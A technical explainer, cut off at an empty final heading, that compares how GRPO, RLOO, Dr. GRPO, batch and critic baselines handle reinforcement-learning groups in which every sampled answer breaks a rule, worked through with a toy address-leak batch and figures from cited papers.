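# Leave-one-out, batch-level and critic baselines compared with GRPO's per-prompt standardization when every sample is a violation

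## What does a baseline do when a language model is trained by reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rating its outputs. A program or another model gives each output a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) separates two main forms. In preference fine-tuning, the score usually comes from a reward model, which is trained on people's judgements to rate answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it comes from a check on the answer itself. Either form can be used to train a model to follow a rule. A short program can detect a forbidden string, while detecting a contemptuous tone probably requires a reward model.

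Most current methods subtract a baseline from each answer's rating and train the model on the difference. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn et al., 2026) counts GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) among the most widely used algorithms for verifiable rewards. In GRPO, the baseline is the average rating of several answers to the same prompt. If the model breaks a rule in every one of those answers, each rating equals the average, and the model learns nothing from any of them. Other methods take their baseline from elsewhere, so they may avoid this problem.

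### From a reward to an update

In each training step, the training software draws a batch of prompts, and the model generates one or more completions (full sampled answers) for each prompt. A reward model or a checking program gives every completion a reward. The software then changes the model's parameters slightly, and the next step starts from the changed model. Many set-ups also subtract a penalty when the model drifts from its starting point. Lambert notes that work with verifiable rewards often omits this penalty, and the arithmetic below omits it too.

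How a reward turns into a change of parameters takes a little calculus. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model answers prompt x with completion y, and R(x, y) for the reward. Training should raise the expected reward J. For one prompt, J is the sum of π(y | x) · R(x, y) over all possible completions, and its gradient (the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises J fastest) is

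∇J = Σ R(x, y) · ∇π(y | x) = Σ π(y | x) · R(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x)

The second step uses the identity ∇π = π · ∇log π to write the gradient as an average over completions that the model generates. Summing over every possible answer to a prompt is infeasible, but the software can estimate this average by sampling completions, multiplying each one's reward by its ∇log π, and taking the mean. The factor ∇log π is the score of the completion, the direction in parameter space that makes the completion more likely.

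This is the REINFORCE estimator, which Williams (1992) defined for small neural networks in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. His rule changes each parameter by a learning rate times (r − b) times the score, where r is the reward and b is a "reinforcement baseline".

The difference r − b is the advantage. A positive advantage makes the sampled completion more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero contributes nothing to the update. When a completion loses probability, other completions must gain it, but the formula doesn't guarantee that those are better. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) and GRPO also cap how far a single batch can move the model. Lambert explains that the cap has no effect on the first update from a fresh batch, and that within its limits PPO behaves much like a plain policy gradient.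 The sign of the advantage therefore shows which way a violation pushes the model.

### Why subtracting a baseline changes nothing on average

It seems as if subtracting an arbitrary number from every reward ought to distort the training. It doesn't, provided that the number does not depend on the completion it is subtracted for. The baseline contributes this to the expected gradient:

Σ π(y | x) · b · ∇log π(y | x) = b · Σ ∇π(y | x)

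= b · ∇ Σ π(y | x) = b · ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all possible completions add up to one whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Subtracting any such b therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged, which is what people mean when they call a baseline unbiased. Choi and colleagues specify that b may depend on the prompt and on anything else that is independent of the sampled completion once the prompt is given. An average that includes the completion's own reward does not meet this condition.

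Suppose a toy model has a single parameter and can give only two answers to a prompt, a compliant one (reward 0) and a violation (reward −10), each with probability one half. With the logistic output that Williams uses as his standard example, the score is +0.5 for the compliant answer and −0.5 for the violation. A positive update to the parameter makes compliance more likely.

| Baseline b | Update from a compliant sample | Update from a violation | Average update |
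|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −50 | +55 | +2.5 |
| 0 | 0 | +5 | +2.5 |
| −5 | +2.5 | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| −10 | +5 | 0 | +2.5 |
| −20 | +10 | −5 | +2.5 |

The last column never changes, as the proof requires, but the middle columns change a great deal. With b = 0 the model learns only from its violations, while with b = −10 a violation produces no update and the model learns only from its compliant answers. The two baselines have the same average effect over many samples, but if compliant answers are very rare in a run, the model with b = −10 has almost nothing to learn from. With b = −20 a violation pushes the model towards more violations, and only the larger push from compliant samples offsets this. Williams observed that when there are two possible outputs, as here, any baseline between their rewards moves the model towards the better output on every sample.

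### Variance

The first row of the table is also unbiased, but it is very noisy. Each sample moves the parameter up or down by about 50, while the average movement, which is the quantity being estimated, is only 2.5. It would take roughly 440 samples to bring the typical error of their average down to 2.5, whereas one sample is enough with b = −5.

Variance measures how far the update from one batch typically is from the average over all the batches the model could have produced. Each training step uses one finite batch, so when the variance is high, many steps go partly in the wrong direction. The damage can also be lasting. Williams considered a unit with two outputs, rewards that are always positive and a baseline of zero. Every sampled output then becomes more likely, whether it is good or bad. The result is a kind of random walk that drifts towards the better output but has some chance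 of settling permanently on the worse one.

A baseline can narrow the spread of the gradient estimates, but, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out, it doesn't change the spread of the rewards themselves. The usual baseline is the value of the prompt, which is the current model's expected reward on it. OpenAI's teaching page *Part 3* gives the intuition that an outcome matching expectations should leave the model unchanged. This is sensible in general, but it causes trouble when the model breaks a rule on a prompt almost every time. A violation is then the expected outcome, so a perfect estimate of the value cancels the penalty almost completely.

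The value is not quite the best baseline for reducing variance, either. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) derives the prompt-dependent baseline that minimizes variance, which is an average of the rewards weighted by the squared length of each completion's score. Williams already knew that this baseline differs from the mean reward and is harder to estimate, and he reported that in Dayan's simulations it sped up learning only slightly. In the toy case above, the value and the variance-minimizing baseline both happen to be −5.

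Some of the noise has nothing to do with the baseline. Choi and colleagues split the variance of a batch of B completions, with m completions for each prompt, into two parts:

variance = (within-prompt variance) / B + m · (between-prompt variance) / B

The gradient's variance comes partly from which answers the model samples for each prompt and partly from which prompts are in the batch. With sixteen completions spread over four prompts, the first part shrinks by a factor of sixteen but the second only by a factor of four. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, with the total number of completions and the quality of the baselines held fixed, eight completions per prompt gave noisier gradients than one. Sampling the same prompt repeatedly is thus an inefficient way to get a baseline, regardless of how that baseline affects violations.

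Papers disagree about how much variance matters for language models. *Back to Basics* (2024) argues that fine-tuning from human feedback is far less prone to destructive, high-variance updates than classic reinforcement learning problems, and in its preliminary comparison the version with the least bias and the most variance reached the highest reward. Choi and colleagues, who train on six kinds of reasoning task at once, call reinforcement learning notoriously unstable and treat variance as the central problem. Both may well be right because their settings differ, so higher variance alone is not a reason to reject a baseline.

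### Four places to get a baseline

The baseline can come from the completions for the same prompt. GRPO samples a group of k completions for each prompt at each step, subtracts the group's mean reward from each completion's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) instead subtracts the mean reward of the other k − 1 completions. The baseline can also come from the whole batch. REINFORCE++, as described in *BASIS* (Gong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), subtracts a single average of the rewards across all prompts. PPO uses a critic, a second model trained alongside the first to predict the expected reward from the prompt and the completion so far. Finally, the developer can fix a constant in advance. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) does this for rewards of 0 and 1 by setting the advantage to 2r − 1, where r is the reward, so every failure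 gets −1 regardless of how the other completions did.

Gong and colleagues compare the first three by accuracy and the computation they need. A critic and repeated sampling both estimate a prompt's value fairly well, but both need a lot of computation. The batch average needs little, but it is the same for every prompt and may be far from the value of any of them. That inaccuracy might help on a prompt where the model always fails.

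### The example batch

Running all the methods on the same numbers makes them easier to compare. Suppose the rule forbids a customer-service model from revealing a customer's home address. A checking program scores a compliant completion 0 and a violation −10, so the penalty size c, the gap between the two scores, is 10. The batch has four prompts with four completions each.

| Prompt | Rewards of its four completions | Violations |
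|---|---|---|
| A | −10, −10, −10, −10 | 4 |
| B | −10, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| D | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Every completion in prompt A's group is a violation, perhaps because the prompt contains a trick that works on the model nearly every time. Prompt B's group includes both violations and compliant completions, so there is something to compare a violation with.

Real reward models seldom give four completions exactly the same reward, so a second version of the batch changes the rewards for prompt A to −10.2, −10.0, −10.0 and −9.8 and leaves the other prompts as they are. All four completions still reveal the address. The differences in reward might reflect something real, such as one answer giving the street without the house number, or they might be noise.

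The graded version assumes that the developers have calibrated the reward model so that 0 means compliance. The checking program doesn't need this assumption, because its 0 means "complied with the rule" by construction. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano et al., 2026) describes the standard way to fit a reward model: people choose between two completions for the same prompt, and the probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 50 to the reward of every completion for a prompt would leave these predictions unchanged, so the model's zero point is arbitrary and may even differ between prompts. Without calibration, a reward of −10 would not by itself show a violation.

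With no baseline, each of prompt A's completions in the first version would have an advantage of −10, and the update would make all four less likely. A baseline of −10 would raise each advantage to 0. An absolute signal is a negative advantage that a violation keeps even when every other sample for its prompt is also a violation. The methods can therefore be compared by whether they give prompt A's completions a negative advantage and, in the graded version, whether all four get one or only those below the group's average.

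## What does GRPO learn from a prompt on which every sample is a violation?

GRPO first appeared in February 2024 in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek on a model for mathematics. The aim was to do without PPO's critic, which is typically about as large as the model it helps to train and has to predict the reward after every token, although the reward model usually rates only the finished answer. GRPO instead standardizes each reward within its group:

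A_i = (r_i − mean of r_1 … r_k) / (standard deviation of r_1 … r_k)

Every token of completion i gets this same advantage. In DeepSeek's own run, each group had 64 completions.

*DeepSeekMath* argues that comparing completions within a group suits reward models because they are trained on comparisons. The argument is weaker for a checking program, because its zero point is meaningful and subtracting the group's mean removes that information.

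### The example batch

Prompt A's four rewards are all −10, so their mean is −10, and their differences from the mean and their standard deviation are all 0. Since 0/0 is undefined, implementations usually add a small constant ε to the denominator, which makes each violation's advantage 0/(0 + ε) = 0, as He, Sun and colleagues (2026) show in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*. The eight compliant completions for prompts C and D also get an advantage of 0, so the update is the same for a prompt on which the model always reveals the address as for one on which it never does.

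Prompt B's mean reward is −2.5. The violation's reward is 7.5 below the mean, and each compliant completion's is 2.5 above it. The population standard deviation, which divides by k, is √((7.5² + 3 × 2.5²)/4), or about 4.33, so the violation gets −1.73 and each compliant completion gets +0.58. Some software divides by k − 1 instead, which gives −1.5 and +0.5. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses software that does this. Prompt A's completions get 0 with either divisor.

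With only two possible rewards, the advantages depend on nothing but the share of the group that complied. If that share is f, then by the formula in *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (Cheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) a violation gets −√(f/(1 − f)) and a compliant completion gets +√((1 − f)/f). For groups of four:

| Violations in the group | Advantage of each violation | Advantage of each compliant completion | Strength of the whole update |
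|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none present | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1.73 | +0.58 | 0.43 |
| 2 | −1.00 | +1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | −0.58 | +1.73 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0 | none present | 0 |

The last column comes from an identity that Bay and Yearick (2026) prove for rewards of 0 and 1 in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. The update from one prompt equals σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, times the average score of the successful completions minus that of the failed ones. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the reward, so the identity also holds for rewards of 0 and −10 if σ is computed with 0 counted as 1 and −10 counted as 0.

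The second column shows that the push against each violation weakens as the model breaks the rule more often, reaching zero for prompt A. Cheng and colleagues saw this in practice when they drew 16 completions per prompt at the start of a GRPO run. On instruction-following prompts, where only 16% of completions succeeded, most completions had a small negative advantage and the rare successes had large positive ones. On physics prompts, where 48% succeeded, the positive and negative advantages were about equal in size.

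### Why a larger penalty doesn't help

Raising the penalty c from 10 to 1,000 to discourage a recurring violation doesn't change the advantages on either prompt. Prompt B's mean becomes −250 and its standard deviation 433, so the violation, 750 below the mean, still gets −1.73 and the compliant completions still get +0.58. Every completion on prompt A still gets 0. Li and colleagues state the general rule that, leaving ε aside, multiplying all the rewards in a group by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change the standardized advantages. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, only the sign of the reward difference matters. The better completion gets +1 and the worse one −1, whether the gap is 1,000 or 0.01.

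The size of the penalty, c, does matter in a mixed group if the reward has other parts, because a large c outweighs them. Suppose the customer-service model can also earn one point for being helpful. With c = 10, a helpful violation scores far below an unhelpful compliant answer. But when all four completions are violations, each loses the same c, so the group's mean also falls by c and the penalty cancels. If one of prompt A's completions earns the helpfulness point, the rewards are −9, −10, −10 and −10, and the advantages are +1.73 for the helpful leak and −0.58 for the other three. GRPO then trains the model to leak the address more helpfully, and these advantages are the same for any value of c.

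Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, skips dividing by the group's standard deviation. On prompt B, the violation's advantage would then depend on the size of the penalty again. It would be −7.5, or −750 with the larger penalty. On prompt A the change makes no difference, because subtracting the group's mean already makes every advantage 0.

### Do advantages explode when rewards are nearly equal?

In the graded version of the batch, prompt A's rewards are −10.2, −10.0, −10.0 and −9.8. The mean is −10 and the standard deviation is only 0.14, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. GRPO therefore makes the least bad of the four samples more likely, even though it is still a violation. That might be a small improvement if the sample scored higher because it left out the house number.

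The best of these completions lies only 0.2 above its group's mean, while prompt B's violation lies 7.5 below its own. The second distance is more than 37 times the first, yet the two advantages are similar in size, 1.41 and 1.73. People often describe this as advantages exploding when rewards are nearly equal. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, similarly argues that a group split seven to one has a tiny standard deviation, so dividing by it inflates the advantages, and that very easy or very hard prompts get systematically larger advantages than evenly split prompts.

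Standardized advantages can't explode, because they have a ceiling. Let a be the largest advantage in a group, ignoring its sign. The advantages sum to zero, so the other k − 1 must together cancel a. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, and is then a²/(k − 1). Dividing by the population standard deviation also makes the squares of all k advantages add up to exactly k. Therefore a² + a²/(k − 1) ≤ k, which gives

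a² ≤ k − 1

In a group of k samples, no advantage can exceed √(k − 1) in magnitude, which is 1.73 for a group of four, 2.65 for eight and 7.94 for DeepSeek's groups of 64. A completion reaches this limit only when all the others share one reward and its own reward differs, as with prompt B's violation.

The seven-to-one group doesn't fit the claim very well either. With rewards of 0 and 1, its standard deviation is 0.33, which isn't tiny compared with 0.50 for an even split. The sample whose reward differs gets an advantage of magnitude 2.65, but the other seven get only 0.38 each, so the average magnitude is 0.66, compared with 1.00 in the evenly split group. By the identity of Bay and Yearick, the strength of the whole update is 0.33, compared with 0.50 for the even split. An even split still moves the model more, if the scores differ equally in both groups.

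Dividing by the standard deviation does give lopsided groups more relative weight, though it does not make the training signal explode. Without the division, the two strengths would be 0.11 and 0.25. Bay and Yearick estimate that on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates, extremely easy or hard problems supply 24.7% of the training signal with the division and 13.9% without it.

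Graded rewards are more of a problem because the standard deviation within a group can be arbitrarily small, so dividing by it can turn a trivial difference in reward into a full-sized advantage. When rewards are only 0 or 1, the standard deviation of a mixed group has a minimum above zero, and Li and colleagues show that for groups of eight it varies by a factor of at most 1.51. They train models to recommend films, books and music, and one of their candidate rewards is the share of people who suggested a given title. If only one of eight lists matches a title, it gets the same advantage whether one person in 40 suggested that title or all 40 did. In one run with this reward, a Llama model drifted out of control after about 850 steps. A different model trained normally after the team added a control on list length, so they regard the amplification as a worst case, not the typical outcome.

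If the small differences in reward are noise, GRPO amplifies them. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that leaving out the division by the standard deviation improved results when rewards were dense and noisy, and made little difference when they were sparse and noise-free. *RAGEN-2* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically by deriving a minimum error for the gradient estimate. This minimum contains a noise term divided by the variance of the prompt's rewards, so with the same noise, it rises as the rewards get closer together. On the graded prompt A, chance may therefore decide which violation becomes more likely. These random effects should cancel out over many steps, but each one adds to the variance of its batch.

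The constant ε in the denominator eventually reverses the amplification. He and colleagues prove that, with ε included, the advantages shrink to 0 as the spread of the rewards does. But with ε set to 0.0001, the value Li and colleagues use, the outer rewards on prompt A would have to lie within about 0.0001 of the mean before their advantages fell to ±0.59. The noise in a reward model is probably far larger than that, so in practice ε limits the amplification only when the rewards are exactly or almost exactly tied.

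### How often does a group have no contrast?

Suppose that the completions for a prompt are independent and that each complies with probability p. All k comply with probability p^k, and all k are violations with probability q^k, so a group has no contrast with probability

p^k + q^k

For a rule that the model nearly always breaks, almost all of this is the second term:

| Compliance probability p | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 16 | k = 64 |
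|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 93.8% |
| 1% | 96.1% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |
| 5% | 81.5% | 66.3% | 44.0% | 3.8% |
| 20% | 41.0% | 16.8% | 2.8% | under 0.1% |

Each entry is the chance that every completion in the group is a violation. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) calculate how low p must be for more than half of all groups to lack contrast. The threshold is 15.9% for groups of four, 8.3% for eight, 4.2% for sixteen and 2.1% for 32. Doubling the group size roughly halves the threshold, so larger groups help when p is 5% but do little when p is 0.1%.

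Using the average p over all prompts underestimates the share of groups without contrast, because p^k + q^k is lowest at p = 50% and rises steeply towards both ends. A mix of easy and hard prompts therefore produces more of these groups than the same number of average prompts. For example, with groups of eight and two prompts that each have p = 50%, less than 1% of groups lack contrast. If one prompt has p = 2% and the other 98%, the average is still 50%, but 85% of groups lack contrast, and half of those consist entirely of violations.

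Measured rates are high, as these results for groups of eight show:

| Source | Task and model | Share without contrast |
|---|---|---|
| *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) | MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 58.8% of training steps (count) |
| He and colleagues | Medium-difficulty MATH problems; six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters | 28% to 45% of groups (count) |
| Bay and Yearick | Big-Math | 44% of groups (estimate from success rates) |
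| Li and colleagues | Recommendations; Qwen3.5-2B before reinforcement learning | 55% to 80% of comparisons (count) |
| Aphale and Liu | Programming; Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at its worst point | 85% of groups (estimate from average success) |

The figure from Yu et al. covers 9,922 of 16,882 steps in a single training log, and the share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late. They don't say which model produced the log, or how many of these groups were all wrong and how many all correct. The split matters here because a group of correct answers, like prompts C and D, wastes computation but leaves no error uncorrected. A rising share of such groups may only mean that the model has learned the material. He et al. do separate the two for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, where 24.8% of groups were all wrong and 15.2% all correct.

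The 85% from Aphale and Liu is less reliable. They calculated it by putting the model's average success rate, which had fallen to 2%, into the formula. They measured that rate on 40 test problems rather than the training prompts, and a single average ignores differences in difficulty, which would raise the true figure. For their DeepSeek-Coder models, which succeeded on 35% to 41% of attempts before reinforcement learning, the corresponding estimate was only about 3% or less.

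None of these figures comes from training a model to follow a rule. They suggest that groups in which every sample gets the same reward are common in GRPO, but the share of those groups made up entirely of violations depends on how consistently the model breaks the rule.

### What still acts on such a prompt

Only the parts of the training objective that don't depend on the reward still act on prompt A. The main one is the KL penalty for drifting from the reference model (the starting point). PPO set-ups often subtract this penalty from the reward. *DeepSeekMath* instead adds it to the loss separately, with a weight of 0.04, so it stays active when every advantage is 0. If the penalty were part of the reward, prompt A's four completions would have slightly different rewards because they drift by different amounts, and the standardization would scale those small differences up to the usual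 size of advantages.

The KL penalty pulls the model back towards the reference model. This pull is zero until the model has moved away from the reference, and it doesn't discourage the violation if the reference model also revealed the address on this prompt. Some set-ups also add an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for varied answers. The bonus spreads probability over more answers whether or not they follow the rule, so a later group may eventually include a compliant answer by chance, and the samples in that group would then have different rewards.

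Many runs use neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus. Aphale and Liu set the weight of the KL penalty to 0 in their main experiments, as do He and colleagues. If there is also no entropy bonus, prompt A's completions contribute nothing to the gradient. The model's behaviour on prompt A can still change, because prompt B's update alters the same parameters. The optimizer may also carry over momentum from earlier steps or shrink the parameters slightly through weight decay. Aphale and Liu suspect that these residual updates gradually degrade the model once most groups no longer have differences in reward, but did not test this separately.

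In a test of whether a KL penalty would help such a model recover, a penalty weight of 0.01 lowered the model's best chance of solving a test problem within ten attempts from 53% to 46%. The same penalty lowered a healthier version's best chance from 82% to 68%. The test used one random seed and one untuned weight, so a different setting might do better.

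## Does a leave-one-out baseline keep the signal?

GRPO gives prompt A's violations an advantage of zero because it subtracts the group's mean, so a different baseline might fix the problem. RLOO changes the baseline only slightly, by leaving each completion's own reward out of the average. It also skips the division by the standard deviation. For k completions of one prompt, the advantage of completion i is

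A_i = r_i − (sum of the other k − 1 rewards) / (k − 1)

RLOO's update for a prompt averages, over the k completions, each completion's advantage times the gradient of its log-probability. If all k completions are violations with reward −c, each completion's baseline, the mean of the other k − 1 rewards, is also −c. Every advantage is then −c − (−c) = 0, so the update is zero. RLOO therefore has no absolute signal either, but in mixed groups it keeps the size of the penalty, which GRPO discards.

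The leave-one-out method is older than its use on language models. In *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019) trained a model to find short routes on a map (the travelling salesman problem). They drew several routes for each map and compared each route with the others. The baseline is "free" because every route is also a training sample. On maps with 20 stops, this took less data to reach the same performance than drawing one route per map. *Double Control Variates for Gradient Estimation* (2021) also credits a 2014 paper by Salimans and Knowles for the idea. In 2024, a team at Cohere applied the method, known as RLOO, to training from human preferences in *Back to Basics*.

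### Leaving out a completion's own reward changes only the scale

Let S be the sum of all k rewards, so that the group's mean is S/k. Then

A_i = r_i − (S − r_i)/(k − 1)

= (k · r_i − S)/(k − 1)

= k/(k − 1) · (r_i − S/k)

The RLOO advantage is thus the reward minus the group's mean, multiplied by a constant. The constant is 2 for a group of two, 1.33 for a group of four and 1.02 for a group of 64. The advantage is therefore zero whenever the reward equals the group's mean.

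The constant does correct a small bias. The other k − 1 rewards are independent of the completion, so subtracting their mean adds no bias. The group's mean includes the completion's own reward with weight 1/k, so subtracting it removes 1/k of the true gradient on average, leaving (k − 1)/k. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) derives the same factor for rewards of 0 and 1.

The bias that leaving one out removes only shortens the expected gradient and doesn't change its direction. With groups of four, a learning rate one third higher makes up for it. *REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO)*, a documentation page for the Swift training library, nevertheless presents unbiasedness as the method's key advantage. *What Broke & Why* tells practitioners to expect RLOO to be "slightly cleaner, not different in kind", which is fair if only the baseline is considered. The larger difference, as Bay and Yearick point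 out, is that GRPO also divides by the standard deviation.

### The example batch

On prompt B, the violation has reward −10 and the other three completions have reward 0, so the violation's advantage is −10 − 0 = −10. For each compliant completion, the other three rewards are −10, 0 and 0, which average −3.33, so its advantage is +3.33. Every completion on prompts A, C and D has an advantage of 0, as under GRPO.

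In general, a violation's advantage is −c times the share of the other completions that complied, and a compliant completion's is +c times the share of the others that are violations. For groups of four with c = 10:

| Violations in the group | Advantage of each violation | Advantage of each compliant completion | Strength of the whole update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none present | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −10.00 | +3.33 | 2.50 |
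| 2 | −6.67 | +6.67 | 3.33 |
| 3 | −3.33 | +10.00 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 0 | none present | 0 |

As with GRPO, the push against each violation weakens as violations become more common. Each of the other completions complies with probability p, so a violation's average advantage is −c · p. With c = 10, that is −5 if the model complies half the time and −0.1 if it complies once in a hundred samples.

Raising the penalty from 10 to 1,000 multiplies every number in the table by 100, so the zeros stay zero. A developer using RLOO can therefore make violations count more in mixed groups, but not in groups like prompt A's.

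In the graded version of the batch, prompt A's rewards are −10.2, −10.0, −10.0 and −9.8, so the RLOO advantages are −0.27, 0, 0 and +0.27. The best of the four leaks still becomes more likely, but only slightly. Prompt B's violation gets an advantage more than 37 times as large, because RLOO advantages scale with the differences in reward. GRPO gave the two prompts nearly equal advantages, 1.41 and 1.73, so RLOO is much less likely to make a large update based on noise in the reward model.

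The penalty also cancels, whatever its size, when one leak earns a point for helpfulness. With rewards of −9, −10, −10 and −10, RLOO gives the helpful leak an advantage of +1 and the other three −0.33 each. Like GRPO, it trains the model to leak the address more helpfully. But this push is a tenth as large as the one against prompt B's violation, whereas under GRPO the two were equal.

RLOO and GRPO differ most in groups of two, where GRPO keeps only the sign of the reward difference. *Back to Basics* shows that with two samples, RLOO raises the probability of the better completion and lowers that of the worse one in proportion to the gap. A gap of 1,000 gives advantages of +1,000 and −1,000, and a gap of 0.01 gives +0.01 and −0.01.

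### Dr. GRPO is RLOO with a different constant

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed Dr. GRPO to remove two biases from GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation causes one of them, by giving extra weight to lopsided groups. Without that division, the advantage is (k − 1)/k times the RLOO advantage, by the algebra above. The paper's appendix gives the same proof.

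| Completion | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, every violation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Graded prompt A, worst and best | −1.41 and +1.41 | −0.20 and +0.20 | −0.27 and +0.27 |
| Prompt B, violation | −1.73 | −7.50 | −10.00 |
| Prompt B, each compliant completion | +0.58 | +2.50 | +3.33 |
| Prompt B, violation, with c = 1,000 | −1.73 | −750 | −1,000 |

GRPO also has a length bias, because it divides each completion's contribution by its number of tokens. It penalizes each token in a wrong answer of 400 tokens only a quarter as much as each token in a wrong answer of 100 tokens, so a model can soften the penalty for a violation by making it longer. When the team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MATH problems with GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. With Dr. GRPO, wrong answers were substantially shorter.

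Liu and colleagues remark that if a model can't produce a single correct answer, reinforcement learning can't improve it because there is no reward signal. Their rewards are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so this is true even without a baseline. With a reward of −10 for each violation, there is a signal, but subtracting the baseline removes it.

They also showed that a model can start from a very low success rate and still learn. One variant of Llama-3.2-3B, which they had trained further on mathematical text, averaged 0.14% on five mathematics benchmarks before reinforcement learning and 20.7% after training with Dr. GRPO. They used no KL penalty, so groups with only wrong answers contributed nothing, and some training groups must have contained correct answers from early on. A model that never complies with a rule has no such groups to learn from.

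### When the KL penalty is part of the reward

There is one common set-up in which RLOO doesn't give prompt A's completions an advantage of exactly 0. *DeepSeekMath* adds the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term, but *Back to Basics* subtracts it from the reward before computing the advantages:

R_i = r_i − β · d_i, where d_i = log(π(y_i | x) / π_ref(y_i | x))

Here π_ref is the reference model, β is the weight of the penalty, and d_i measures the completion's drift, which is positive if the current model is more likely than the reference model to produce that completion. By default, Swift also puts the penalty in the reward for RLOO and in the loss for GRPO.

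In an all-violation group every r_i is −c, so c cancels and only the drift remains:

A_i = −β · k/(k − 1) · (d_i − mean of d_1 … d_k)

Suppose the drifts of prompt A's four leaks are 4, 2, 1 and 1, and β is 0.1, the value the Cohere team used for dialogue. The rewards become −10.4, −10.2, −10.1 and −10.1, and the advantages are −0.27, 0, +0.13 and +0.13. The last two leaks become more likely because they drifted less than the group's average. All four leaks reveal the address, but this doesn't affect the advantages.

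These advantages aren't an absolute signal, because they always sum to zero and don't depend on the penalty. They can even be zero when the model has drifted towards violations. Suppose the reference model leaked the address half the time and the current model always leaks it, with each leak exactly twice as likely as before. Every completion then has a drift of log 2, or 0.69. Subtracting the group's mean cancels that as well, so all four advantages are 0. *DeepSeekMath* doesn't subtract a group average from the KL term, so that term would still make these leaks less likely.

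If the reference model almost always leaks the address, the KL penalty lowers the reward for a compliant answer. Suppose training has raised the probability of one such answer from 0.1% to 50%. Its drift is log 500, or 6.2, so the KL penalty subtracts 0.62 points when β is 0.1. That is small compared with a leak penalty of 10, but it would matter if the developer had set the leak penalty at 0.5.

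### The 2024 comparison with PPO

The experiments in *Back to Basics* did much to make the case for simpler methods than PPO. The Cohere team trained Pythia-6.9B to summarize Reddit posts, and trained both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues. In each case, a reward model fitted to human preferences supplied the rewards. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's outputs with reference summaries or with the dialogue responses that people had preferred. These are the percentages of comparisons that the trained models won:

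| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, k = 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, k = 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT, k = 4 | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

RAFT trains the model only on the best of the k samples, so on a prompt like A it would train the model to imitate a leak. The moving-average baseline needs only one completion per prompt because it is the mean of all rewards so far in the run, and it still beat PPO on all three tasks. Doubling RLOO's samples from two to four improved its results on two tasks and worsened them on the third, and the average win rate rose only from 61.3% to 61.9%.

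The 32-percentage-point gap on Llama probably overstates PPO's weakness. PPO's answers on that task averaged 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO with four samples, and a judge asked which response is more helpful will tend to mark down such short ones. The team also tried three learning rates for RLOO but only two for PPO. DPO, which learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, won 61.9% on the same task, so PPO's 32% win rate looks more like the result of a failed run than the best a critic can do.

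Two further tests examined individual components of PPO, using Llama-7B on the dialogue data. One varied λ, a setting between 0 and 1 in generalized advantage estimation (GAE), PPO's usual method for computing advantages. With λ = 0, each token's advantage depends mostly on the critic's predictions for the partial answer. With λ = 1, it is the reward the answer actually received from that point on, minus the critic's prediction as a baseline. The training reward rose with each increase in λ, from 0 to 0.5, 0.95 and 1. In this test, at least, using the critic's predictions as a baseline did less harm than substituting them for the actual reward.

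The other test removed PPO's clipping, the cap on how far one batch can move the model. Performance didn't suffer and may have improved slightly. Clipping had affected less than 5% of the loss on average, as expected with only two gradient steps on each batch. Clipping might matter more in a set-up that takes many steps on the same samples.

None of these results bears directly on groups where every sample is a violation. The learned reward model and the KL penalty inside the reward would have made exact zeros very rare. The team measured average reward and win rate, not how often a model repeated a particular mistake.

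### What later work found

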